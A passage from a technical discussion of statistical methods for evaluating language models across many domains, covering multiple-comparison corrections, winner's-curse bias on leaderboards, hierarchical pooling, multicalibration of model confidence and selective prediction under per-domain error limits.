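Whether Benjamini-Hochberg flags a domain with 10 correct depends on the other domains. If it is the only domain scoring that low, it is not flagged, because its p-value is above the 0.1% limit for the first rank, but it is flagged if at least two other domains also score 10 or lower. The procedure is more lenient when several scores are low because chance rarely produces that many. Most of them are probably real failures, so one doubtful flag adds little to the share of flags that are wrong.

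A false discovery rate (FDR) limit applies to the list of significant results as a whole. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports 166 tests, of which 77 passed Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%. About four of those 77 could be false on average, and the procedure does not identify which. The FDR guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated. Domains with separate, unrelated questions meet this condition.

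Both corrections tend to be stricter than necessary on small samples, because scores can only be whole numbers. In the running example, Bonferroni's true familywise error rate is 2.8%, well below the permitted 5%. Arawjo found the same pattern in simulated comparisons of right-or-wrong results, where Bonferroni's error rate was 1% with 30 questions and 2.6% with 100. Benjamini-Hochberg had slightly more power than Bonferroni to detect the best option (26% compared with 21%).

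The larger problem is missed failures. If true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the previous section, about eight of the 50 domains are below 70%, but the Bonferroni correction would flag about one. A domain that passes the test could still be unreliable.

Madras and colleagues measured this trade-off using a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that remains valid however the tests are correlated. It lowered the FDR to about the 10% target but also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. Part of that loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. Their own method, DISCO, instead uses the number of hypotheses it actually tests, and they report that it made more true discoveries than comparable methods at the same target.

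### Auditing groups that overlap

Domains often overlap. A question about the tax treatment of medical expenses might belong to tax law, medicine and arithmetic. Bonferroni still works, but it is stricter than necessary because it counts nearly identical groups as separate chances of a false alarm. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a method that accounts for the overlap. They designed it to check whether algorithms treat demographic groups differently, but it works for any grouping.

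The quantity of interest is each group's gap, its average score minus a target such as the required accuracy. To bound all the gaps at once, the auditor uses the bootstrap:

1. Resample the full set of graded answers with replacement, keeping each answer's group labels.
2. For every group, calculate how far the resampled gap is from the original one, and scale this error by the error expected for a group of that size.
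3. Record the largest scaled error across all the groups.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that the largest error stays below 95% of the time.

That value sets the margin for every group's bound. Because resampling keeps the labels together, two groups that share most of their questions have similar errors, so including both raises the maximum little more than including one. The scaling prevents the smallest groups, which have the noisiest scores, from making the margin uselessly wide for the other groups.

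Cherian and Candès prove that, as the number of answers grows, the probability that all the bounds hold at once approaches 95%. This is true even for some infinite collections of groups, such as all possible age ranges. An auditor can therefore look at the results before choosing which groups in the collection to discuss. Cherian and Candès call this use of the method certification, because it can show that a model performs adequately in a group.

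To flag groups on which a model performs badly, they apply Benjamini-Hochberg to p-values from bootstrap standard errors. They chose this weaker guarantee because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. For right-or-wrong scores and a target fixed in advance, they prove that overlapping groups produce the kind of positive correlation that Benjamini-Hochberg allows. In an audit of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. These groups had rates of false "high-risk" labels more than 5 points above average.

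The guarantees rely on large samples. In simulations, bounds designed to all hold at once 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time with 100 or 200 observations, and 88% to 91% with 1,600. The bounds are also wide for small groups. With 50 separate domains of 20 questions each, the 95% margin is about 3.1 standard errors, or 28 points. Even a domain with 20 correct answers out of 20 could be certified only as above 72%, so a firm that requires 75% accuracy could not certify any domain.

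Two papers replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood, which finds the weights on the observed answers that best fit a proposed gap. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports more accurate coverage than the bootstrap with far less computation. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerated size. It offers a strict test for formal findings and a more sensitive test, which allows more false alarms, for early warnings.

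### JANUS

An evaluator can also create fake groups to estimate how many failures to expect by chance. JANUS, a procedure from *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026), uses this idea. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether the input is long, and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.

For each property, JANUS calculates the error rate on discovery questions that have it minus the error rate on those that don't. It then creates decoys by randomly shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has the same group sizes as the real property but no connection to the errors, so any difference it shows is due to chance. For each possible threshold on the size of the difference, JANUS estimates the share of false findings as

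(number of real properties × share of decoys that pass) ÷ number of real properties that pass.

JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then uses the holdout questions to check each property that passed. It confirms a pattern only if the same group still has the higher error rate, by at least 10 points.

Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS on answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a controlled audit, the model had to find a code in a document containing linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six patterns. In the strongest, the error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of look-ups and 7.5% on the rest. Four others were combinations that included a long chain, so these five amount to one finding. In the sixth, the error rate was 22.5% when the relevant rows were near the ends of their tables and 50% otherwise.

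The researchers also tested JANUS on samples from two public benchmarks. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2, which uses long documents. JANUS confirmed no patterns on either benchmark. SliceLine, a conventional search tool, produced groups that looked alarming, including one on LongBench v2 with a 93% error rate.

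Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, with the same holdout check, selected the same six patterns and none on the benchmarks. At 5% it selected only two. To compare false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that no real patterns remained. They measured power by simulating audits of the same size with one real pattern.

| | Properties tested | Any false report, JANUS | Any false report, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | JANUS confirms a real 15-point gap |
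|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled audit | 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

JANUS made more false reports than Benjamini-Hochberg in all three cases. One reason is that it used only 100 decoys for each benchmark, so a large chance difference might not appear among them. With 1,000 decoys, its false reports on LongBench v2 fell from 8.4% to 3.7%, which is still more than with Benjamini-Hochberg. Given these results and the lack of a proven FDR guarantee for JANUS, an evaluator has little reason to prefer it.

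An audit of this size can miss even large gaps. JANUS confirmed a real 5-point gap in at most 1% of simulations. To be confirmed 80% of the time, a gap had to be about 36 points with the two smaller lists of properties and 46 points in the LongBench v2 setup. JANUS confirmed no patterns on the benchmarks, but that is weak evidence that the model's errors are evenly spread.

### The worst domain and other rankings

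Reporting only the worst domain still has the multiple comparisons problem, because finding it requires comparing all 50. It also creates selection bias, because the lowest-scoring domain is probably weak and also scored below its true accuracy by chance, so its score overstates the weakness. If true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest-scoring of the 50 domains has an average score of 45% but an average true accuracy of 60%.

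This happened in one of the JANUS experiments, which tested 34 properties of LongBench v2 questions. On the discovery questions, the error rate was 36 points lower when the text was dense with names. The p-value was 0.8%, which looks convincing for a single test but not for the best of 34. On the holdout questions, the difference shrank to 5 points.

The same bias, known as the winner's curse, inflates the top scores on leaderboards. To measure it, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, re-ranked the models, and checked how far the new leader's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled this excess to estimate the inflation on the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first with 79.2%. The estimated inflation was 0.9 points, more than the 0.8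 points by which a new model typically took the lead in 2025.

The bias is much larger for the worst of 50 domains, because each domain has only 20 questions, compared with 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The surest remedy is to retest the worst domain on new questions. Xu and colleagues checked their correction this way on 14 benchmarks, choosing the leader on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

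An interval can account for the selection without new questions, but it can be very wide. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a method that considers only the samples in which the same option would have come first. When the top options are nearly tied, the interval can be infinitely long, so a hybrid version limits it using wider intervals that hold for every option. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) get shorter intervals by adding some randomness to the choice of winner.

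Full rankings are even more uncertain. *csranks* (2024), which introduces software for this problem, found that Germany's rank in mathematics on an international school test could be anywhere from 7th to 24th, even though the test has far more than 20 answers per country. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) shows that when noise is as large as the true differences, a large share of the cases on a short list of extremes don't belong there. The noise in the running example is nearly that large.

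Evaluators can report groups instead of ranks. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the top tier on SWE-bench Verified because the data did not show which were better. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) sorted 97 employers into four grades, chosen so that a random pair of employers had only a 5% chance of being in the wrong order. An evaluator could grade domains the same way, but 20 questions per domain would probably allow only a few grades.

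### Whether pooling makes correction unnecessary

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model deals with multiple comparisons automatically. Their first objection to corrections such as Bonferroni is that these protect against false flags when there is no true difference, but true differences in social science are almost never exactly zero. They care more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size.

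Their second objection is that classical corrections widen the interval around each estimate but leave the estimate unchanged, even though it is probably too extreme. Partial pooling moves the estimate toward the average. In the normal model from the previous section, it multiplies a domain's distance from the average, measured in standard errors, by √w, where w is the weight on the domain's own score. Because w is small when domains differ little, the correction is strongest in that case.

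The table shows this for a domain with 10 of 20 correct.

| Standard deviation between domains | Pooled estimate | Chance true accuracy is below 80% | Chance it is below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 79% | 77% | Below 0.1% |
| 5 points | 73% | 95% | 26% |
| 10 points | 63% | 99% | 84% |
| 13 points | 60% | Above 99% | 92% |

Gelman and colleagues supported their argument with simulations based on a study of test coaching in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, but only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model had the drawback of finding far fewer differences, with at least one in only 5% of simulations, but 89% of them had the right sign.

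This argument requires the domains to be exchangeable, as in any hierarchical model. The results must be on the same scale, which is true of accuracy but not of a mixture of accuracy, cost and speed. The assumed distribution of true accuracies must be roughly right. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies more on the statistical model. They accept that Bonferroni is reasonable when true differences are close to zero. Their example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which was one of about 20 comparisons the researcher could have made.

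The last condition is the hardest to check. Liao, Berg and McMurry (2018), in *A robustified posterior for Bayesian inference*, warn that a wrong assumption about the distribution causes the worst errors for the largest effects, which here are the failing domains an evaluator is looking for. *Robust Bayesian FDR Control using Bayes Factors* (2013) describes a related advantage of p-values, which only have to be correct for domains that are not failing, however accuracy is distributed among the failing ones. According to *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021), an evaluator who relies on pooling also can't set the exact false positive rate in advance.

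The objection that differences are never exactly zero is also weaker for AI evaluation than for social science. It applies to a test of whether a domain's accuracy equals the 80% average, since few domains will match it exactly. But an evaluator can instead test whether accuracy meets a required level, and many domains could truly meet it.

Pooling can provide a kind of FDR control if the evaluator uses it to make decisions. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) shows how in a study of hiring discrimination. The problem has a similar structure to the domain problem, with many employers and only a few observations of each. Researchers sent employers fictitious job applications, some with names typical of white Americans and some with names typical of black Americans. In one experiment, each job received two applications with each type of name.

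Suppose an employer called back both white applicants and neither black one. If race made no difference, two callbacks would go to the two white applicants one time in six, so this result is far from statistically significant. But the data from all the employers suggested that at most 56% of those making two callbacks did not discriminate. The pattern also occurred in 34% of such cases, twice as often as chance would produce. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the employer was not discriminating is at most

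(1/6 × 0.56) ÷ 0.34 ≈ 27%.

Kline and Walters then ask when an auditor should investigate. If a false accusation and a missed case each have a fixed cost, the best rule is to investigate when

probability of discrimination > cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed case).

This rule also limits false discoveries. If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 80%. Each employer investigated then has at most a 20% chance of being innocent, so on average at most 20% of those investigated are innocent. A fixed p-value cutoff does not limit this share. If only two of 50 domains are failing, a test with a 5% false-positive rate produces 2.4 false flags on average, so more than half of the flags will probably be wrong even if the test catches both failures.

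In the running example, with failure defined as accuracy below 70%, the 80% threshold flags every domain with 10 or fewer correct answers. Under the beta-binomial model, about 13% of those flags would be false. The threshold limits false flags only if the beta-binomial model accurately describes how accuracy varies across domains, an assumption Benjamini-Hochberg doesn't need.

The two approaches can therefore disagree about the same domain. With 10 of 20 answers correct, the p-value against 80% accuracy is 0.26%, so Bonferroni does not flag the domain. Yet under the pooled model, the domain's accuracy is about 84% likely to be below 70%, which is a much stronger claim than being below 80%. The approaches still disagree if the test is against 70%, because the p-value is then 4.8% and Bonferroni would flag only domains with 6 or fewer correct answers.

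Bonferroni limits the chance of flagging any domain when none is failing, without assuming anything about how much domains vary. The pooled probability is instead the chance that this particular domain is failing, given its score and the spread of accuracy across domains. The 84% assumes the spread is known to be 10 points, but 50 domains are too few to estimate it that precisely.

The choice between them depends on how serious a mistake would be. A developer deciding where to test next can act on an 84% chance, since a false alarm only means asking a few more questions. A regulator about to restrict a product has more reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on a statistical model. An evaluator can also use both methods, by choosing the three domains most likely to be failing under the pooled model and asking 60 new questions in each. The Bonferroni correction then has to cover only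 three tests, and it would have about an 88% chance of detecting a domain whose true accuracy is 60%.

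## Correcting a model's stated confidence within each domain

A table of domain scores helps a firm decide whether to use a model for tax work, but it is less useful to someone reading a single tax answer. A score of 80% in tax law averages over easy questions about filing deadlines and hard ones about foreign trusts. The model's confidence varies from answer to answer, so it can separate easy questions from hard ones. If that confidence were well calibrated in tax law, the reader could rely on an answer given at 97% confidence and check one given at 55%.

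An evaluator can therefore use graded answers to correct the model's confidence, while leaving the answers themselves unchanged.

### Corrections that use only the confidence score

The standard methods fit one correction to all answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several of them on image and document classifiers and found that temperature scaling, one of the simplest, was often the most effective. It divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a number T before converting them to probabilities. For an answer that is either right or wrong, this amounts to

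log-odds of corrected confidence = log-odds of original confidence ÷ T.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the model's stated confidence by a number T, so with T = 2, 90% confidence becomes 75%. The evaluator picks the T that makes the graded results most probable. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. Histogram binning groups answers into bins by stated confidence and replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin. Isotonic regression also gives every answer in a bin the same corrected confidence, but it chooses the bin boundaries from the data and keeps corrected confidence from falling as the original confidence rises.

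These methods suit the general overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured, but they can't fix opposite errors in two domains. Their only input is the original confidence, so two answers with the same confidence always get the same correction. In the two-domain example from the first section, the model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time in domain A and 65% in domain B. Correcting domain A requires a T of about 0.5, and correcting domain B requires about 2.2. The best single T for both is 1, which changes nothing. Isotonic regression also leaves every answer at 80%.

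An alternative is to fit a separate correction in each domain. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) extends temperature scaling to several domains. With 20 questions per domain, even a simple upward or downward shift has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. On average, the shift makes confidence worse unless the true gap between confidence and accuracy in that domain is larger than that. Separate corrections also conflict when domains overlap. A question about the tax treatment of medical expenses could get one correction for tax law and another for medicine.

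### Multicalibration and the patching algorithm

Multicalibration handles overlap by requiring confidence to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even when groups share questions. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it in research on fairness. It addresses cases such as a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community but harms the members who would repay. The paper's collection contains every group that a reasonably simple rule could identify from the data. Requiring calibration in every conceivable group would demand nearly perfect predictions, which no small sample can support.

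For a language model, the prediction is its confidence and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. Confidence is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group and every confidence level v,

|accuracy of the group's answers at confidence v − v| ≤ α.

We can call each combination of a group and a confidence level a cell. To reach multicalibration, an algorithm repeatedly finds a cell with a large error and corrects it, a step known as patching. In the version that later work on language models uses, each round has three steps:

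1. For every cell, calculate the share of all answers it contains, multiplied by the square of the gap between accuracy and confidence.
2. In the cell with the largest result, replace the confidence with the measured accuracy.
3. Recalculate the cells, and stop when the remaining errors are below a set limit.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions, all at 80% confidence, and the evaluator chooses two groups: tax questions and questions that need a calculation. The table shows four types of question, with 100 of each.

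| | Accuracy | Original confidence | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, no calculation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tax with calculation | 50% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Calculation, not tax | 70% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Neither | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score, all questions | | 0.205 | 0.185 | 0.1825 | 0.180 |

The tax group has an accuracy of 65% and an error of 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.011. The calculation group has an accuracy of 60% and a larger error of 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.020, so the algorithm corrects it first, lowering its confidence to 60%. The tax questions now at 60% confidence have an accuracy of 50%, so the second patch lowers their confidence to 50%. The other calculation questions are still at 60% confidence but have an accuracy of 70%, so the third patch raises their confidence to 70%.

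Both groups are now calibrated at every confidence level. The model is still 10 points underconfident on questions in neither group because no patch applied to them. Adding a group that contains all questions would fix this in three more patches.

Each patch lowers the Brier score by exactly the error calculated in the first step. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove more generally that multicalibration can be achieved with almost no increase in squared error. They assume enough data to measure each cell's accuracy well.

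### How quickly the data run out

In the running example, 50 domains and ten confidence levels make 500 cells, with an average of two answers in each. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated in a cell with two answers at 80% confidence. Any patch then makes the confidence worse. There is a 64% chance that both answers are correct, and the patch raises confidence to 100%. There is a 32% chance that one is correct, which lowers confidence to 50%, and a 4% chance that neither is, which lowers it to zero.

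A standard error of 5 points would take 64 answers per cell, or 32,000 in total. Splitting every domain by a yes-or-no property, such as whether a question needs a calculation, would double the total. Patching also has the selection problem described in the previous section, because the cells with the largest measured errors tend to be the ones where chance inflated the error most.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on the number of graded examples their algorithm needs. The bound is proportional to

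log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × smallest group's share^1.5).

Adding more groups of the same size therefore costs little, but halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 45.

An evaluator with 1,000 answers can instead make fewer adjustments by applying one global correction and then a single shift per domain, which partial pooling shrinks toward zero. If a model gives 80% confidence throughout a domain and gets 10 of 20 answers right, this method lowers its confidence to 63%, the pooled estimate calculated earlier, rather than to its raw accuracy of 50%. Like other pooled estimates, the result is less noisy but understates severe failures.

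### Multicalibration on language models

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to language models. Its motivating example is a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about academic citations in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics, so its errors cancel.

Prompts usually lack group labels, so the researchers grouped them in two ways. They clustered prompts with similar meanings, and they had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was about mathematics. The original confidence was the probability the model gave to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether its answer was correct. They tested four older models on six sets of questions. The table shows average Brier scores on MMLU.

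| Correction | Uses groups | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.305 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.230 |
| Linear scaling (similar to Platt scaling) | No | 0.228 |
| Basic patching | Yes | 0.252 |
| Modified patching | Yes | 0.225 |
| One adjustment per group | Yes | 0.224 |

Basic patching did worse than the two methods that ignore groups. Detommaso and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in small cells. Their modified version uses larger cells, such as all of a group's answers above a given confidence level, and fits a two-parameter curve in each cell instead of a single value. It ends when the error on a separate set of answers stops falling, or when the next cell to patch is too small. The last method in the table adjusts each group once, without splitting it by confidence level.

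Linear scaling, which does not use the groups, achieved about 95% of the best method's reduction in Brier score. Modified patching had the lowest error in 10 of 16 subjects, but its advantage over linear scaling was usually small. In law, for example, modified patching reduced the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.126 to 0.009, equivalent to reducing a gap of 36 percentage points to 9. Linear scaling reduced it to 10.

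The formal guarantee is also weak for small domains. Detommaso and colleagues allow each group an average squared gap of up to α divided by the group's share of all answers. With α = 0.001, a domain with 2% of the answers could have an average squared gap of 0.05, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points, and still meet the definition.

### When an ordinary correction is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran patching and related algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular data, images and text. They judged each correction by the calibration error in the worst of 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated within groups too, which left little to correct.

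Correction could also make a model worse. On MEPS, a dataset about medical spending, a small neural network had a worst-group error of 8.6 points and an accuracy of 86.4%. With the original patching algorithm, the error was 10.4 points, an increase that could be noise, and accuracy fell to 83.5%. On mortgage data, the split that gave the best worst-group calibration held back 40% of the training examples for the correction, which lowered accuracy by about 2%.

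Patching was more useful on images and text, where it reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, compared with four for isotonic regression. For DistilBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to detect toxic comments, patching lowered the worst-group error from 6.0 to 4.3 points, and isotonic regression lowered it to 3.2. For a model that classified product reviews, patching left a smaller worst-group error than isotonic regression (4.7 points against 7.8) but lowered accuracy by 2 points. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying an ordinary correction first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

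*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) develops a newer algorithm and attributes part of the difficulty to having to round confidence to a fixed set of values at every step.

These results may understate the need for correction in chatbots. The models in the study were trained to predict the outcome directly, and *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives theoretical reasons why such training can produce multicalibration on its own. A chatbot's confidence in its answers doesn't necessarily come from such training, and the 36-point gap in law shows how inaccurate that confidence can be.

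The study also used more data than an evaluator with few questions per domain would have. Its tabular datasets had 10,000 to 200,000 examples, and Hansen and colleagues excluded groups smaller than 0.5% of a dataset. In a test with 1,000 questions, a group of that size would have five. An evaluator who doesn't retrain the model loses no training data, but still has to divide the graded answers between fitting the correction and testing it.

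### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Answers can be grouped by features other than their subject. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, also grouped answers by the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had a larger model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim, or treated more than one answer as plausible. The larger model saw neither the original question nor the correct answer.

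Correcting confidence by topic can miss large differences within a topic. After one such correction, 87 computer-security answers had between 70% and 80% confidence. They looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But for 34 of them the model had considered several plausible answers, and only 17 of those 34 (50%) were correct, compared with 48 of the other 53 (91%). The Wilson intervals are 34% to 66% and 80% to 96%, so the difference is clear. It is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose this example from 39 topics and ten questions about reasoning.

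The Brier scores are better evidence, because they cover thousands of answers that the researchers had not used to fit the corrections.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
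| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from topic groups to both | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

As in the earlier study, the ordinary correction produced most of the total improvement. On MMLU, though, it did so mainly by correcting the average confidence. Qwen3-8B was right 83% of the time, and giving every answer 83% confidence would score 0.139, almost the same as histogram binning. The original confidence therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reasoning groups added information that it lacked.

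Reasoning groups also suit small samples, because each group includes answers from every domain. The larger model found explicit uncertainty in about half of the reasoning it analyzed. In the running example, such a group would have about 500 answers, while each domain has 20. The approach requires access to the model's written reasoning. That reasoning doesn't have to describe accurately how the model reached its answer, as long as its features help predict errors.

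Adding reasoning groups left average calibration by topic about the same. Corrections based on reasoning groups alone made topics better calibrated than histogram binning did, which suggests that some errors follow the same pattern across subjects. But they did not fully replace topic groups. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the squared gap in the worst topic was 0.192 with reasoning groups alone and 0.090 with topic groups. Even 0.090 means a gap of 30 percentage points, although some of that is noise.

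Adding groups can also make the result worse. Fedorova and colleagues construct a case in which an extra group causes the algorithm to assign the same confidence to different kinds of answers. The algorithm can no longer separate them after that, and the final Brier score is higher than it would be without the extra group.

### Applying a correction to new targets

A correction fitted on one set of questions can fail on another. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on each of four benchmarks and applied them to the other three. In three of the 12 combinations, the topic-based correction was worse than no correction. The correction fitted on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B was right only 21% of the time, worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432. Reasoning groups transferred better than topic groups. Adding them to topic groups improved the Brier score in all 12 combinations, and using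 them alone usually improved it further.

The agent being evaluated can also change. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* examined a system that reads the start of a coding agent's run and predicts whether the run will succeed. An evaluator can save money by ending the run once the system's confidence reaches 95%. The audit tested the system on each of ten agents in turn, after training it on the other nine. As the first section described, the overall gaps were small but individual ones were large.

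When the system predicted that GPT-5 mini would succeed, its average confidence was 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. The audit then shifted the system's confidence to account for each agent's true success rate, which nobody would know in advance. This reduced the overall gap for failure predictions from 10.6 to 4.2 points. Even after this correction, the gap for GPT-5 mini's success predictions was still 14 points, down from 19, and failure predictions for two Claude models were off by about 11 points.

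Most agents did not have this problem. When the same trained system scored two unfamiliar agents, their gaps typically differed by 2 points for success predictions and 4 points for failure predictions. But the errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted across the different training agents, tasks and confidence thresholds used in the audit, so they are probably not due to chance.

Results on a second benchmark did not show whether these errors come from the agents or from the original test. On that benchmark, the system made no success predictions for GPT-5 mini. It made 45 failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6, with a gap of 6 points and an interval from −11 to 26. The audit did not test any recalibration method.

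A small average gap across known agents is therefore weak evidence that a threshold will be safe for a new one. Checking the new agent directly can take fairly few graded predictions when its confidence is high, because even a few errors are informative. Suppose an evaluator grades 20 predictions made at 97% confidence. A well-calibrated agent has only a 2% chance of making three or more errors. If the agent's true accuracy is 78%, as with GPT-5 mini, the chance is about 85%.

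## Letting a model abstain under an error limit for each domain

An evaluator may only need to know that few of the answers a model gives are wrong, not how accurate the model is in each domain. This is true of a firm that passes doubtful tax questions to a human adviser. In selective prediction, the model answers when an uncertainty score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. Some benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, encourage abstention by subtracting points for wrong answers but not for abstentions.

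The uncertainty score can be 100% minus the model's confidence, or any other number that tends to be higher for wrong answers. It doesn't have to be calibrated, because only the ranking of the answers matters. Two quantities describe the result:

answer rate = questions answered ÷ all questions

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

The table shows how they could change with the threshold for a model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right.

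| Minimum confidence to answer | Questions answered | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Selective risk | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 30% | 9 | 3% | 5.2% |
| 85% | 600 | 60% | 42 | 7% | 9.0% |
| 75% | 700 | 70% | 63 | 9% | 11.0% |
| 60% | 850 | 85% | 119 | 14% | 16.1% |
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 200 | 20% | 22.2% |

Suppose the firm accepts errors in at most 10% of answers. At a minimum confidence of 75%, 9% of the answers in the sample were wrong, which seems to meet this limit, but the true error rate may be higher. The last column gives the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest true selective risk that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For a minimum confidence of 75%, the bound is 11%, which exceeds the limit, so the firm should use a minimum of 85% and let the model answer 60% of the questions.

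A threshold chosen by its observed error rate alone often fails to keep errors under the limit. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) ran simulations with 200 graded examples and a 5% limit, and thresholds chosen this way broke the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. Thresholds based on Clopper-Pearson bounds never broke it, but they let the system answer less than 1% of the inputs.

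### From the cost of errors to a limit on errors

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces selective prediction to C. K. Chow, who derived rules in 1970 that balance the cost of errors against the cost of abstaining. For example, if a wrong answer costs $100 and a human adviser costs $20, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener described the problem as a trade-off between selective risk and answer rate, without using costs.

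In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) argued that the relative harm of errors and abstentions is often hard to specify, as when an autopilot hands control back to a driver. They let the user set a limit on selective risk instead, and their algorithm guarantees that limit up to an allowed chance of failure. It sorts graded examples by confidence and searches for the most permissive threshold that meets the limit. At each step it calculates an upper bound on the risk, then loosens the threshold if the bound is below the limit and tightens it otherwise. Because each step is another test, the algorithm divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of steps, which is 13 for about 5,000 examples.

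One test of this method used an image classifier with 93.5% accuracy and a 1% error limit set at 99.9% confidence. The classifier answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

Developers can also train a language model to abstain instead of adding a threshold afterward. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers rather than from better decisions about when to abstain.

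### Limits that hold overall but fail in a domain

A single threshold can meet the limit across all questions while exceeding it in some domains. In the table above, a minimum confidence of 85% leaves 600 answers, of which 42 are wrong, so the overall selective risk is 7%. If the model answers equally often in all 50 domains, each has 12 answers. If five of those domains contain 18 of the errors, their combined selective risk is 18 ÷ 60, or 30%, while the other 45 have a combined risk of about 4%.

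Zhou and Wang found differences this large in a detector of AI-generated images. They set one threshold, meant to keep fakes to at most 20% of the images the detector accepted as real. The share of fakes among accepted images was 2% or less for two image generators, but 23% to 30% for two others.

Abstaining can also widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model abstained on half of the inputs. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair color in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

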